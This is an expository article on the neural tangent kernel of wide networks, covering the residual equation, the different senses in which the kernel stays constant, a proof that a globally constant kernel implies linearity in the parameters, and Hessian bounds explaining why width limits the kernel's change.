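# The constant tangent kernel of wide neural networks and the convergence of gradient descent

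## The tangent kernel and how it governs training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them until the function's outputs match a set of known examples. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The network's tangent kernel is a function of two inputs that measures how much a gradient step that changes the output on one input also changes the output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the kernel and used it to study training through the network's outputs instead of its parameters. In certain very wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, and an optimisation problem that looks intractable then behaves almost like a linear one. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical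 Physics*, count this among the few limits in which theorists can solve a network's training exactly. They add that a constant kernel cannot describe a network that reorganises its internal representations as it learns.

### A two-layer network and its training

A network with a single hidden layer is enough to show how all this works. It takes an input x, a vector of d numbers, and returns one number:

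f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to m.

Each term in the sum is a neuron. Neuron j takes the dot product of the input with its own weight vector wⱼ, applies a fixed non-linear function σ (the activation), and multiplies the result by an output weight aⱼ. Common activations are tanh and ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. The number of neurons, m, is the width. The vector w, without a subscript, contains all the trainable parameters. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) studies this network with ReLU. Most of the paper holds the output weights fixed and trains only the first layer, so w has md entries. With a thousand neurons and images of 28 by 28 pixels, w has 784,000 entries.

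Before training, each entry of every wⱼ is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each aⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A sum of m independent random terms with mean zero typically has size on the order of √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the output's typical size from growing with the network's width.

Drawing the weights with variance 1 and dividing each layer's output by the square root of its input width is called NTK parameterisation, after the neural tangent kernel. (Strictly, the first layer should also carry a factor 1/√d, which does not depend on the width and is left out of the formula above.) The older convention has no such factor and draws smaller random weights instead. Both conventions describe the same set of functions, but the derivatives with respect to the weights differ, so the same step size has a different effect. Jacot and colleagues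 train with a step size of 1.0, far larger than usual, and compare the result to a conventional network of width 100 trained at 0.01.

The training data are n inputs x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ. The residual r is the vector of errors, with entries rᵢ = f(w; xᵢ) − yᵢ, and the squared loss is

L(w) = ½‖r‖² = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ².

The loss is zero exactly when the network reproduces every label. Its gradient is a sum over examples, ∇L(w) = Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(w; xᵢ), in which ∇ always means the derivative with respect to the parameters. Gradient descent with step size η replaces w by w − η∇L(w), again and again. Gradient flow is what remains when the steps become infinitely small, a differential equation in the parameters:

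dw/dt = −∇L(w).

Proofs often treat gradient flow first, because the calculus is cleaner, and then control the extra error that finite steps bring in.

### Why reaching zero loss needs an explanation

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Convex functions are easy to minimize by gradient descent because any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The squared loss is convex as a function of the network's outputs, but not as a function of the parameters, because the outputs depend non-linearly on the parameters.

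A model with two parameters, u and v, is enough to see the trouble. Let the input x be a single number and let

f(u, v; x) = ux + v².

The loss is not convex in (u, v) when the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with label 1. The model fits both examples perfectly at (u, v) = (0, 1) and (0, −1), but at the midpoint (0, 0) both outputs are 0 and the loss is 1. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. The gradient also vanishes at (0, 0), so gradient descent that starts there never moves.

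Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2021) show in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that when a model has more parameters than examples, the loss is generally not convex even near the solutions. The solutions then form a curve or surface, and unless it is flat, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution, however small. The toy model has the same property if its second example is dropped. It then fits the remaining example wherever u + v² = 1, which is a parabola. The points (1 − s², s) and (1 − s², −s) lie on the parabola, but their midpoint does not. The loss at the midpoint is s⁴/2, which is positive for every nonzero s, however close together the two points are.

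The matrix of second derivatives of the loss gives the general reason:

Σᵢ ∇f(w; xᵢ) ∇f(w; xᵢ)ᵀ + Σᵢ rᵢ Hᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the model Hessian at xᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output (not of the loss) with respect to the parameters. The left-hand sum never has negative eigenvalues, but its rank is at most n. With many more parameters than examples it is zero in most directions, and there the right-hand sum decides the curvature. The residuals rᵢ can have either sign, so that curvature can go up or down.

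Du and colleagues start from an experiment that Zhang and co-workers published in 2016, in which networks reached zero training loss even after the experimenters replaced the true labels with random ones. The usual explanation is that such networks have far more parameters than training examples. This explains why parameters with zero loss exist, but not why gradient descent, which uses only the local slope, should find them.

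Several researchers tried to explain convergence from the shape of the loss surface alone. Soudry and Carmon proved in 2016 that when md is at least n, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero training error. But a ReLU network's loss has kinks, and Du and colleagues point out that it is hard to show that gradient descent reaches a differentiable minimum. An older argument, based on the physics of disordered magnets, implies that bad local minima are exponentially rare, but Huang and Deng note that nobody has verified its assumptions for practical architectures. Training only the output weights aⱼ would make the problem convex, since f is linear in them, but it would produce a different function from training the first layer.

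### The tangent kernel

The approach that worked gives up on following the parameters and follows the outputs. Suppose one wants to raise the output at x by a small amount ε. The shortest parameter step that does so, to first order, is ε∇f(w; x)/‖∇f(w; x)‖². Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, work out what this step does to the output at some other input z. It changes by

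ε ∇f(w; x)·∇f(w; z) / ‖∇f(w; x)‖²,

again to first order in ε. The inner product in the numerator is the tangent kernel:

K(x, z) = ∇f(w; x)·∇f(w; z).

The kernel is symmetric in x and z, and it depends on the current parameters w. It does not involve the labels, the loss or the training algorithm. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) stress this in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* because much of the literature presents the kernel as a feature of training, when it is a property of the model.

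Evaluating the kernel on all pairs of training inputs gives the n by n kernel matrix K(w), with entries K(xᵢ, xⱼ). If J is the matrix whose i-th row is ∇f(w; xᵢ), then K(w) = JJᵀ, which is the form *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses. K(w) has no negative eigenvalues, since vᵀK(w)v = ‖Jᵀv‖² ≥ 0 for any vector v.

For the two-layer ReLU network with a trained first layer, the kernel has a simple form. The derivative of f with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx/√m if neuron j is active on x, meaning wⱼ·x ≥ 0, and zero otherwise. (ReLU has no derivative at exactly zero, and counting the neuron as active there is a convention.) Since aⱼ² = 1,

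K(x, z) = (x·z) × (the fraction of neurons active on both x and z).

An entry is therefore large when the two inputs point in similar directions and activate many of the same neurons. It is zero when the inputs are perpendicular or activate no neurons in common.

The meaning of a kernel entry is easy to check by hand in the toy model. The model's gradient at input x is (x, 2v), so K(x, z) = xz + 4v². At u = 0 and v = ½, this becomes K(x, z) = xz + 1. To raise the output at x = 1 by 0.1, the formula adds 0.05 to each parameter. The table compares the change the kernel predicts at several inputs with the change found by recomputing the output.

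| Input z | K(1, z) | Predicted change at z | Actual change at z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1025 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.095 | 0.0975 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2025 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.1 | −0.0975 |

The output at 0.9 moves almost as far as the output at 1. At −1, where the kernel value is zero, the output hardly changes, and at −3, where the value is negative, it moves the opposite way. The prediction is off by 0.0025 in every row, which is the square of the 0.05 added to v. This error comes from the model's curvature in its parameters, so the prediction would be exact for a model that is linear in its parameters.

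A raw kernel entry depends on both how well two gradients line up and how long they are. K(1, 3) is twice K(1, 1), even though 3 is not more similar to 1 than 1 is to itself. Charpiat and colleagues therefore divide by the lengths of both gradients, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1; for the inputs 1 and 3 it is about 0.89. They wanted to measure how similar two inputs are to the network, to explain an odd result in their own work. They had trained a network to align satellite photographs with building maps, using badly aligned maps as labels, and over three rounds of training and re-aligning the median error fell from 18 pixels to 3.5. They explain that training on one input also changes the outputs for inputs with similar gradients, so the errors in their labels average out. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same gradient similarity to the fine-tuning of large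 language models.

### The residual equation

Training steps on all n examples at once, and the kernel gives the combined effect. Under gradient flow the parameters move at the rate dw/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ ∇f(w; xᵢ). By the chain rule, the output at any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training set, then changes at the rate

df(w(t); x)/dt = ∇f(w; x)·dw/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) rᵢ.

So every training example pushes on the output at x in proportion to its own current error and to its kernel value with x. Now let x run over the training inputs. The labels do not change, so each residual changes exactly as fast as the corresponding output, and the n equations fit into one line:

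dr/dt = −K(w(t)) r.

The convergence proofs rest on this equation. Du and colleagues derive it for their two-layer network, with the opposite sign convention for the residual. The derivation uses only the chain rule and the squared loss, so the equation is exact at any width. The same argument works for a different loss, with the derivative of the loss with respect to each output in place of rᵢ. With finite steps, the equation holds to first order in η, since one step of gradient descent changes the residual by −ηK(w)r plus an error of order η².

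The loss itself falls at the rate

dL/dt = −rᵀK(w)r = −‖∇L(w)‖².

Since K(w) has no negative eigenvalues, the loss can never rise under gradient flow, but it can stall. In the toy model with two examples, the residual at (0, 0) is (−1, −1) and the kernel matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so their product is zero. The model is wrong on both examples, but no small change of its parameters can, to first order, raise both outputs together. This cannot happen if K(w) is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are strictly positive), because some change of the parameters can then correct any given combination of errors.

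The equation would be linear in r, and easy to solve, if the matrix in front were constant, but that matrix depends on w(t), which changes throughout training. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) points out that the equation is therefore not self-contained. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives a companion equation for the kernel's rate of change, which depends on the residuals and the network's second derivatives, so the kernel and the residuals each affect how the other changes.

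If K did not change, the equation for the residual would be easy to solve. For a single number, dr/dt = −kr has the solution r(t) = e^(−kt) r(0). A symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the residual along each one shrinks in the same way, by the factor e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. When every eigenvalue is positive, the whole residual goes to zero exponentially fast. If an eigenvalue is zero, the part of the residual along its eigenvector does not change. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) equates the fixed-kernel dynamics with those of kernel regression, a classical method that predicts the value at a new point from a weighted sum of its kernel values with the training points.

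How far training departs from this picture depends on how much the kernel changes, and in the toy model it changes a lot. Suppose gradient flow starts at u = 0, v = ½, with the same two examples. Both residuals are −0.75, and the kernel matrix is twice the identity. If the matrix stayed constant, both residuals would be −0.276 at time t = 0.5. Instead, v grows towards 1, the kernel grows with it, and the residuals at that time are −0.052. By the end of training the kernel matrix has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), so the two inputs, which had no influence on each other at the start, are strongly coupled. Here the change speeds up training, but the residual equation doesn't guarantee this in general. A kernel that drifted towards a zero eigenvalue could stop training.

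The easy solution therefore applies to a real network if K(w(t)) stays close to its starting value during training and the starting matrix has all its eigenvalues safely above zero. Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel of a fully connected network with a smooth activation tends to a non-random limit at initialisation as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, one after another. They also proved that, for the squared loss, the kernel stays at this limit over any finite training time, and that the limit is positive definite for inputs on the unit sphere if the activation is not a polynomial.

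## What it means for the kernel to be constant

Jacot and colleagues proved two results, one about initialisation and one about training. Later work added a third, that in a very wide network the kernel is nearly the same everywhere in a region around the initial parameters. These are separate claims with separate proofs, and some can hold where others fail, but writers often combine them in one phrase. For example, *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describes the kernel as converging to "a time-independent and parameter-independent limit".

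### Three claims about a wide network

Let K(w; x, z) be the kernel's value at parameters w, let w₀ be the random starting parameters, and let w(t) be the parameters at training time t. For any two inputs x and z, each claim holds with a probability that approaches 1 as the width m grows.

- Limit at initialisation: K(w₀; x, z) approaches a fixed number K∞(x, z), the same for every random draw of w₀.
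- Constancy along the path: K(w(t); x, z) stays close to K(w₀; x, z) at every time t up to some fixed T.
- Constancy in a ball: K(w; x, z) is close to K(w₀; x, z) at every w within a fixed distance R of w₀.

Only constancy along the path involves training, and this is the kind that the training theorem of Jacot and colleagues establishes. The theorem covers more than gradient descent on a fixed loss. The outputs may be driven by an outside signal, such as one from a second network that learns at the same time, provided that the signal's total size over the training time doesn't grow with the width. For the squared loss, the signal is the residual, which only shrinks during training, so it meets this condition. The theorem holds the training time T fixed while the width goes to infinity, so it doesn't rule out that the kernel of a network of given width drifts far from its initial value if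 the network trains for long enough.

Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, give separate names to the limit at initialisation and to constancy during training. Yang had shown a year earlier that the limit at initialisation exists for a wide range of architectures, including transformers, but that proof did not extend to training. The difficulty appears once a network has two hidden layers. The second layer multiplies the first layer's output by a random matrix W, and backpropagation multiplies by its transpose Wᵀ. At initialisation, treating W and Wᵀ as independent still gives the right kernel. After a training step this no longer works, because the first layer's output has changed by an amount that contains Wᵀ, and the second layer multiplies that change by W. The diagonal entries of WWᵀ are sums of squares, so they do not average out to zero as they would if the two matrices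 were independent. Yang and Littwin track this extra term and prove that the network's outputs evolve according to the limiting kernel over any fixed number of steps.

### Which claim implies which

If the kernel is constant in a ball, it is also constant along any path that stays inside the ball. Under gradient flow, the parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖ and the loss falls at rate ‖∇L‖², so the integral of the squared speed is at most the starting loss L(w₀). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the distance travelled by a fixed time T is at most √(T·L(w₀)). The starting loss does not grow with the width because of the factor 1/√m in the network, so one ball of fixed radius contains the path up to time T at every width.

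Training until the loss reaches zero needs a separate convergence argument, since T is then infinite. For the squared loss, Liu and colleagues give one and show that a fixed radius is still enough. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, warns that this generally fails for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so the weights eventually leave any given ball.

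The kernel can be constant along the gradient flow path without being constant near it, because the path is a single curve in a high-dimensional space. For example, the model f(u, v; x) = ux + v² has kernel xz + 4v². Suppose it starts at (0, 0) and the only training example is x = 1 with label 1. The derivative of f with respect to v is 2v, which is zero at the start, so gradient flow never moves v. It moves u from 0 toward 1, and the loss goes to zero. The kernel equals xz along the entire path, but it differs wherever v is not zero, including at points arbitrarily close to the path.

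The path also depends on the training algorithm, while the function K(w; x, z) does not. If the toy model starts at (0, ½) instead, with the same example, gradient flow changes u and v together and stops near (0.27, 0.86), where K(1, 1) has risen from 2 to about 3.9. An algorithm that adjusts one parameter at a time, beginning with u, also fits the example exactly, but it stops at (0.75, 0.5) with K(1, 1) still equal to 2. Constancy in a ball is therefore the most useful of the claims, since it covers every algorithm that stays within the ball.

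The limit at initialisation is independent of the other two. In the previous section the toy model started from fixed parameters, with no randomness in its kernel at all, and its kernel matrix still went from twice the identity to rows (5, 3) and (3, 5). For the opposite case, Jacot and colleagues describe a model that adds up P random functions f₁, …, f_P with trainable coefficients θ₁, …, θ_P:

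f(θ; x) = (1/√P) Σₚ θₚ fₚ(x).

The linear model (1/√P) Σₚ θₚ fₚ(x), where the fₚ are random functions, has the kernel (1/P) Σₚ fₚ(x) fₚ(z). This does not contain θ, so the kernel is exactly constant during training for any P. It still varies from one draw of the random functions to the next. If the functions are drawn independently, it varies less as P grows, but otherwise the variation can persist. For example, if a single coin toss at initialization decides whether to double the model's output, the kernel is either its original value or four times that, however large P is.

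In a convergence proof, the limit at initialisation mainly helps to show that the starting kernel matrix is positive definite, because a fixed limiting matrix is easier to study than a random one. The limit also identifies the kernel, which matters for predicting what the trained network will compute.

### A kernel that is constant everywhere

If the kernel is constant over the whole parameter space, the model must be linear in its parameters. Liu and colleagues state this as an equivalence: for a differentiable model, K(w; x, z) does not depend on w if and only if

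f(w; x) = w·φ(x) + f₀(x)

for some vector-valued function φ and some function f₀. ("Linear" here allows the constant term f₀.) One direction is immediate. The gradient of such a model with respect to w is φ(x), so the kernel is φ(x)·φ(z) at every w.

The converse, that a constant kernel implies a model linear in w, is less obvious. The kernel gives the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, but not their directions. If all the gradients rotated together as w changed, the kernel would stay the same but the model would be non-linear. The proof shows that this cannot happen over the whole space. It uses only the entries K(w; x, x) = ‖∇f(w; x)‖². Fix one input x, write f(w) for the output, and let c be the constant length of the gradient. If c is zero then f is constant, so suppose c is positive.

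The gradient has norm c everywhere, so a path that starts at any point w₀ and follows dw/dt = ∇f(w) moves at speed c and has length ct after time t. Along the path, f increases at rate c², so it gains c²t. Since f can change by at most c per unit of distance, the ends of the path are at least c²t/c = ct apart. The path itself has length ct, so it must be the straight segment between its ends. With g = ∇f(w₀), this gives w(t) = w₀ + tg for all t, positive and negative, and the gradient equals g all along the line.

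Next, take any point v with the same output as w₀, and compare it with a point far along the line. The outputs at v and at w₀ + tg differ by c²|t|, so

c²|t| ≤ c‖v − w₀ − tg‖.

Squaring both sides and dividing by c² gives

c²t² ≤ ‖v − w₀‖² − 2t g·(v − w₀) + c²t².

The terms c²t² cancel, which leaves 2t g·(v − w₀) ≤ ‖v − w₀‖² for every t. The right-hand side is fixed, so g·(v − w₀) must be 0. Otherwise the left-hand side would grow without limit as t goes to either plus or minus infinity, depending on the sign of g·(v − w₀). So all points with the same output as w₀ lie in a plane perpendicular to g.

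(The printed proof in the appendix of Liu and colleagues' paper omits the factor c on the right of the first inequality, and has t² where c²t² belongs in the next line. As printed, the t² terms cancel only if c = 1. Restoring the factor repairs the argument.)

It follows that f is linear. For any point v, let t = (f(v) − f(w₀))/c² and p = w₀ + tg. Then f has the same value at p as at v and the same gradient g at p as at w₀, so g·(v − p) = 0. Substituting for p gives f(v) = f(w₀) + g·(v − w₀), which is linear in v.

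The result requires a continuous gradient, which ReLU networks do not have. Two ReLU neurons that share a weight w can compute f(w; x) = ReLU(wx) + ReLU(−wx) = |wx|. The kernel is |x||z| at every w except zero, but the model is not linear in w, because its slope changes sign at zero. Vincze (2025), in *An Application of Brouwer's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives the length of a vector as the same kind of exception, and proves that a convex function with a continuous gradient of constant length must be linear up to a constant. Vincze asks whether the theorem holds without convexity. It does, because the straight-line argument above uses only the continuity of the gradient.

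A tanh network of finite width is not linear in its weights, so its kernel cannot be constant over the whole parameter space. For example, take the two-layer network from the previous section with activation σ = tanh. When all the first-layer weights are zero, K(x, x) is exactly ‖x‖² at any width. At a random initialization w₀, it is ‖x‖² times the average of σ′(wⱼ·x)² over the neurons, and that average is about 0.46 for a wide network and an input of length 1. The difference between the two kernel values does not shrink as the network gets wider, but the distance from w₀ to the origin grows. That distance is about √(md), or 885 for a thousand neurons and images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a ball of fixed radius around w₀ excludes the origin once the network is wide enough.

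### A kernel that is constant on a ball

The equivalence between a constant kernel and a model linear in w does not hold on a ball. One example is f(w; x) = x‖w − a‖, where x is a number and a is a fixed point outside the ball. The gradient with respect to w is x times the unit vector pointing from a to w, so the kernel for inputs x and z is xz at every w in the ball. But the model is not linear in w, because the points with equal output form pieces of spheres around a.

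The departure from linearity can be large. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, and a is at distance 2 from the origin. For x = 1, the output at the centre is 2. After a move of distance 1 at right angles to the direction of a, the linearised model still gives 2 because it keeps the gradient from the centre, while the true output is √5, or about 2.24. The gradient has turned by about 27 degrees without changing its length.

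The proof fails here because it needs t to go to infinity, but the straight line leaves the ball at a finite t. Sakai (1996) notes in *On Riemannian Manifolds Admitting a Function Whose Gradient Is of Constant Norm* that many functions have a gradient of constant length locally. Sakai's general way to construct them is to take the signed distance to a smooth surface. On the whole of Euclidean space, the only such functions are linear functions plus a constant.

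Every linear model has a constant kernel on a ball, but a model with a constant kernel there need not be linear. Linearity matters less for convergence than one might expect. For example, split the parameters into d blocks b₁, …, b_d and let f(w; x) = Σᵢ xᵢ‖bᵢ − aᵢ‖, with every aᵢ far enough away that f is differentiable on the ball. The kernel is then x·z throughout the ball, and its matrix is positive definite whenever the training inputs are linearly independent. As long as gradient flow stays in the ball, the residuals obey dr/dt = −Kr with a constant K, exactly as for a linear model.

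Belkin avoids the gap by stating the wide-network result for the gradient ∇f(w; x), which does not depend on w in the ball at infinite width. A constant gradient is equivalent to linearity even on a ball. Liu and colleagues treat a constant kernel and a linear model as equivalent throughout, but this does not affect their theorems about wide networks. Those theorems bound the model Hessian, and a small Hessian makes the kernel nearly constant and the model nearly linear.

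At finite width, the network is only approximately linear in its parameters, and being close to a linear function does not guarantee a nearly constant kernel. For example, the function w + ε sin(w/ε) of a single parameter w never differs from w by more than ε. But its derivative, 1 + cos(w/ε), oscillates between 0 and 2, so its kernel oscillates between 0 and 4 however small ε is. A bound on second derivatives rules out such oscillations.

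### Linear in the parameters, not in the input

A model that is linear in its parameters can still be a nonlinear function of its input. For example, the polynomial w₁ + w₂x + w₃x² is quadratic in x, but for a fixed x it is linear in the three weights, so its kernel at inputs x and z, 1 + xz + x²z², does not depend on them. Conversely, the model f(u, v; x) = uvx is linear in x but not in (u, v), and its kernel, (u² + v²)xz, changes with the weights.

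For a very wide network inside the ball, the linearised model is

f(w₀; x) + (w − w₀)·∇f(w₀; x).

The parameters appear only in the factor w − w₀. The input x passes through the network's gradient at the initial weights w₀, which for the two-layer network has the entries aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)x/√m. With tanh as the activation, these entries are non-linear functions of x. Belkin therefore calls the result a kernel machine, meaning a predictor built from kernel values, rather than a linear predictor in x.

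The difference affects how much data the model can fit. A predictor that is linear in the pixels of a 28 by 28 image has 784 weights, so it cannot match arbitrary labels on more than 784 images. The linearised network with a thousand neurons has 784,000 weights, each multiplying its own non-linear function of the image. It can match any labels on the training set if the gradients at the training images are linearly independent, which is equivalent to the kernel matrix being positive definite at initialisation.

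## Why greater width makes the kernel change less

The earliest proofs that a wide network's kernel stays constant follow the network along its training path. A later argument uses only the network's second derivatives and holds throughout a ball around the initial parameters.

### The proofs of 2018 and 2019

Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. They assume an activation with a bounded slope and a bounded second derivative, which includes tanh but not ReLU. They remark that this smoothness simplifies the proofs and does not seem strictly necessary. They hold the training time fixed and let the hidden layers become infinitely wide one after another, starting with the layer nearest the input. This order is a convenience of the proof, since layers in real networks are finite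 and often equally wide. They say the result could in principle be strengthened to let all the widths grow together.

The theorem also gives a formula for the constant kernel, built up layer by layer. Leave out the biases (trainable constants added to each neuron's input) and start with Σ₁(x, z) = K₁(x, z) = x·z/d, the kernel of a network with no hidden layer. For each hidden layer l, let (u, v) be a pair of normal variables with mean zero, variances Σₗ(x, x) and Σₗ(z, z), and covariance Σₗ(x, z). Then

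Σₗ₊₁(x, z) = E[σ(u)σ(v)],

Kₗ₊₁(x, z) = Kₗ(x, z) · E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] + Σₗ₊₁(x, z).

The term Σₗ₊₁ comes from the weights of the top layer, and the product comes from all the weights below it. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, E[σ′(u)σ′(v)] is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. In this case, the product is the kernel of a two-layer network with fixed output weights, up to the factor 1/d.

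The proof of constancy also works upwards through the layers. Jacot and colleagues show that each hidden activation, and each weight above it, changes by order 1/√m during training. The top layer's weights contribute the sum of m terms, αⱼ(x)αⱼ(z)/m, to the kernel, where αⱼ is the activation of neuron j. Each term changes by order m^(−3/2), so the m terms together change the kernel by at most order 1/√m. A similar argument bounds the change in the contribution from the weights below.

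Jacot and colleagues also measured the kernel at finite width. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers, either 500 or 10,000 neurons wide, on a simple function of two coordinates, using ten random starts at each width. After 200 steps the kernel had visibly grown in the 500-neuron networks but had stayed almost fixed in the 10,000-neuron ones. In another experiment, narrower networks converged faster. Jacot and colleagues suggest that the growing kernel explains this, because multiplying the kernel by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the step size by that constant.

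In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) extended the result from the kernel to the network itself. They showed that in the infinite-width limit, the network learns in the same way as its linearisation at the initial parameters. With squared loss, the predictions of networks trained from different random starts then follow a Gaussian process, meaning that their values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. The theory is exact only at infinite width, but in experiments on networks of practical size, Lee and colleagues found excellent agreement between the original network and its linearised version across different architectures, optimisation methods and losses.

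### A small Hessian means a nearly constant kernel

Liu and colleagues explain the constant kernel by the size of the model Hessian H. They measure this size by the spectral norm ‖H‖, the largest factor by which H can stretch a vector. If ‖H‖ is at most ε for every input of interest throughout a ball of radius R around the initial parameters w₀, then the kernel changes by at most a constant times εR in that ball.

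To prove this, take any w in the ball. The gradient at w differs from the gradient at w₀ by the change that accumulates along the straight segment between them:

∇f(w; x) − ∇f(w₀; x) = ∫₀¹ H(w₀ + s(w − w₀)) (w − w₀) ds.

The segment lies inside the ball, so the vector under the integral never has length more than ε‖w − w₀‖, which is at most εR. Hence

‖∇f(w; x) − ∇f(w₀; x)‖ ≤ εR.

Now let g and g₀ be the gradients for input x at w and at w₀, and let h and h₀ be the gradients for input z. The change in the kernel is

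g·h − g₀·h₀ = (g − g₀)·h + g₀·(h − h₀).

Both differences have length at most εR, and h is at most εR longer than h₀. The change is therefore at most

εR (‖g₀‖ + ‖h₀‖ + εR).

If the gradients at initialisation have bounded length, this is of order εR, which completes the proof.

The same assumption also keeps the network close to its linearised model. By Taylor's theorem, their outputs differ by ½(w − w₀)ᵀH(w − w₀), with H evaluated somewhere on the segment between w₀ and w, so the difference is at most ½εR² in absolute value.

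Liu and colleagues' optimisation paper gives a corresponding bound for the full kernel matrix K(w) = JJᵀ. Each of the n rows of J is the gradient for one training example and changes by at most εR, so J changes by at most √n·εR. If the spectral norm of J stays below G throughout the ball, K(w) changes by at most 2G√n·εR.

These bounds hold for any twice-differentiable model and don't depend explicitly on width. They give a constant kernel in a wide network if ε shrinks as the width grows while the length of the gradients stays the same.

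### The two-layer network in numbers

The two-layer network with fixed output weights, f(w; x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x), has a very simple Hessian. No weight belongs to two neurons, so a second derivative that mixes weights of different neurons is zero. When the input is a single number x, each neuron has one weight and H is a diagonal matrix with entries

Hⱼⱼ = (1/√m) aⱼ σ″(wⱼx) x².

The spectral norm of a diagonal matrix is the largest absolute value of its entries. Since aⱼ is +1 or −1, ‖H‖ is at most Bx²/√m, where B is the largest value of |σ″|. For an input with d coordinates, each diagonal entry becomes a d by d block, (1/√m) aⱼσ″(wⱼ·x)xxᵀ, and the bound becomes B‖x‖²/√m.

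The squared length of the gradient is the kernel value

K(x, x) = ‖x‖² · (1/m) Σⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x)².

For any two inputs, the kernel is an average over the neurons, so it tends to a fixed number as the width m grows. The second derivatives of the network's output shrink like 1/√m, while the length of its gradient stays about the same.

For tanh, B is about 0.77, and K(x, x) at initialisation is about 0.46 for an input of length 1. At width 100, this value typically varies by about 0.035 between random draws. The table gives the resulting bounds for all parameters within distance 1 of the starting point.

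| Width m | ‖H‖, at most | Error of the linearised model, at most | Change in K(x, x), at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.077 | 0.038 | 0.11 (24%) |
| 10,000 | 0.0077 | 0.0038 | 0.011 (2.3%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00077 | 0.00038 | 0.0010 (0.23%) |

Every hundredfold increase in width divides the bounds by about ten. The parameters still have a large effect on the output in this region, since a step of length 1 along the gradient changes the output by about 0.68 to first order at any width.

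One such step at width 10,000 moves each neuron's weight vector by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, for a total distance of √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1. To first order, each neuron raises the output by 0.01 × 0.01 × σ′, where the first factor is 1/√m and the second is the movement. The average of σ′ is about 0.61, so the 10,000 contributions add up to about 0.61. Each neuron's second-order contribution depends on the square of its movement and is at most ½ × 0.01 × 0.77 × 0.01², or about 0.0000004, so all 10,000 add up to at most 0.004.

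The bound on the kernel is close to the best possible for the whole ball. In the direction in which K(x, x) changes fastest, a step of length 1 changes it by about 0.74/√m to first order, while the table's bound is about 1.05/√m. Gradient descent generally doesn't take that direction. When it trains on a single example, it moves neuron j by an amount proportional to aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)/√m, so the first-order change in K(x, x) is proportional to

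(1/m^(3/2)) Σⱼ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·x)² σ″(wⱼ·x).

The signs aⱼ are random, so the sum is typically of order √m and the first-order change is of order 1/m. The second-order change is also of order 1/m. The kernel of this network therefore moves much less during training than it could within the ball.

A ReLU network has no Hessian at its kinks, but greater width still makes its kernel change less. With fixed output weights, K(x, x) for an input of length 1 is the fraction of neurons active on x, which is about one half at the start. It changes only when neurons switch on or off, and switching neuron j requires moving its weights by at least |wⱼ·x|. The fraction rises most for a given total movement when the inactive neurons nearest their threshold switch on. A total movement of length 1 can switch on at most a fraction of about 0.78/m^(1/3), which is 3.6% of the neurons at width 10,000 and 0.8% at a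 million. The largest possible change within that distance therefore shrinks more slowly with width than it does for tanh. Du and colleagues' convergence proof for ReLU networks relies on counting the neurons that can switch.

### The largest entry and the length of a vector

There is no general reason for second derivatives to shrink faster than first derivatives as a model grows. Liu and colleagues attribute the faster shrinking in wide networks to the difference between two norms of the same vector. That vector is b = ∂f/∂α, the derivative of the output with respect to the vector α of hidden activations αₖ = σ(wₖ·x). In the two-layer network, bₖ = aₖ/√m.

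The output is linear in α, so the Hessian is a weighted sum, H = Σₖ bₖTₖ, where Tₖ is the matrix of second derivatives of αₖ with respect to the weights. For any two unit vectors u and v,

|uᵀHv| ≤ Σₖ |bₖ| |uᵀTₖv| ≤ (maxₖ |bₖ|) · Σₖ |uᵀTₖv|.

Let uₖ and vₖ be the parts of u and v that belong to neuron k. Then |uᵀTₖv| is at most B‖x‖²‖uₖ‖‖vₖ‖, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum over all neurons is at most B‖x‖², however many neurons there are. The Hessian is therefore no larger than a constant times the largest entry of b.

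The squared gradient, on the other hand, adds up contributions from all the entries:

K(x, x) = Σₖ bₖ² σ′(wₖ·x)² ‖x‖².

This is comparable to the squared Euclidean length of b. Each of the m entries of b has squared size 1/m, so b has length 1, while its largest entry has size 1/√m. At width 10,000, the largest entry is a hundredth of the length.

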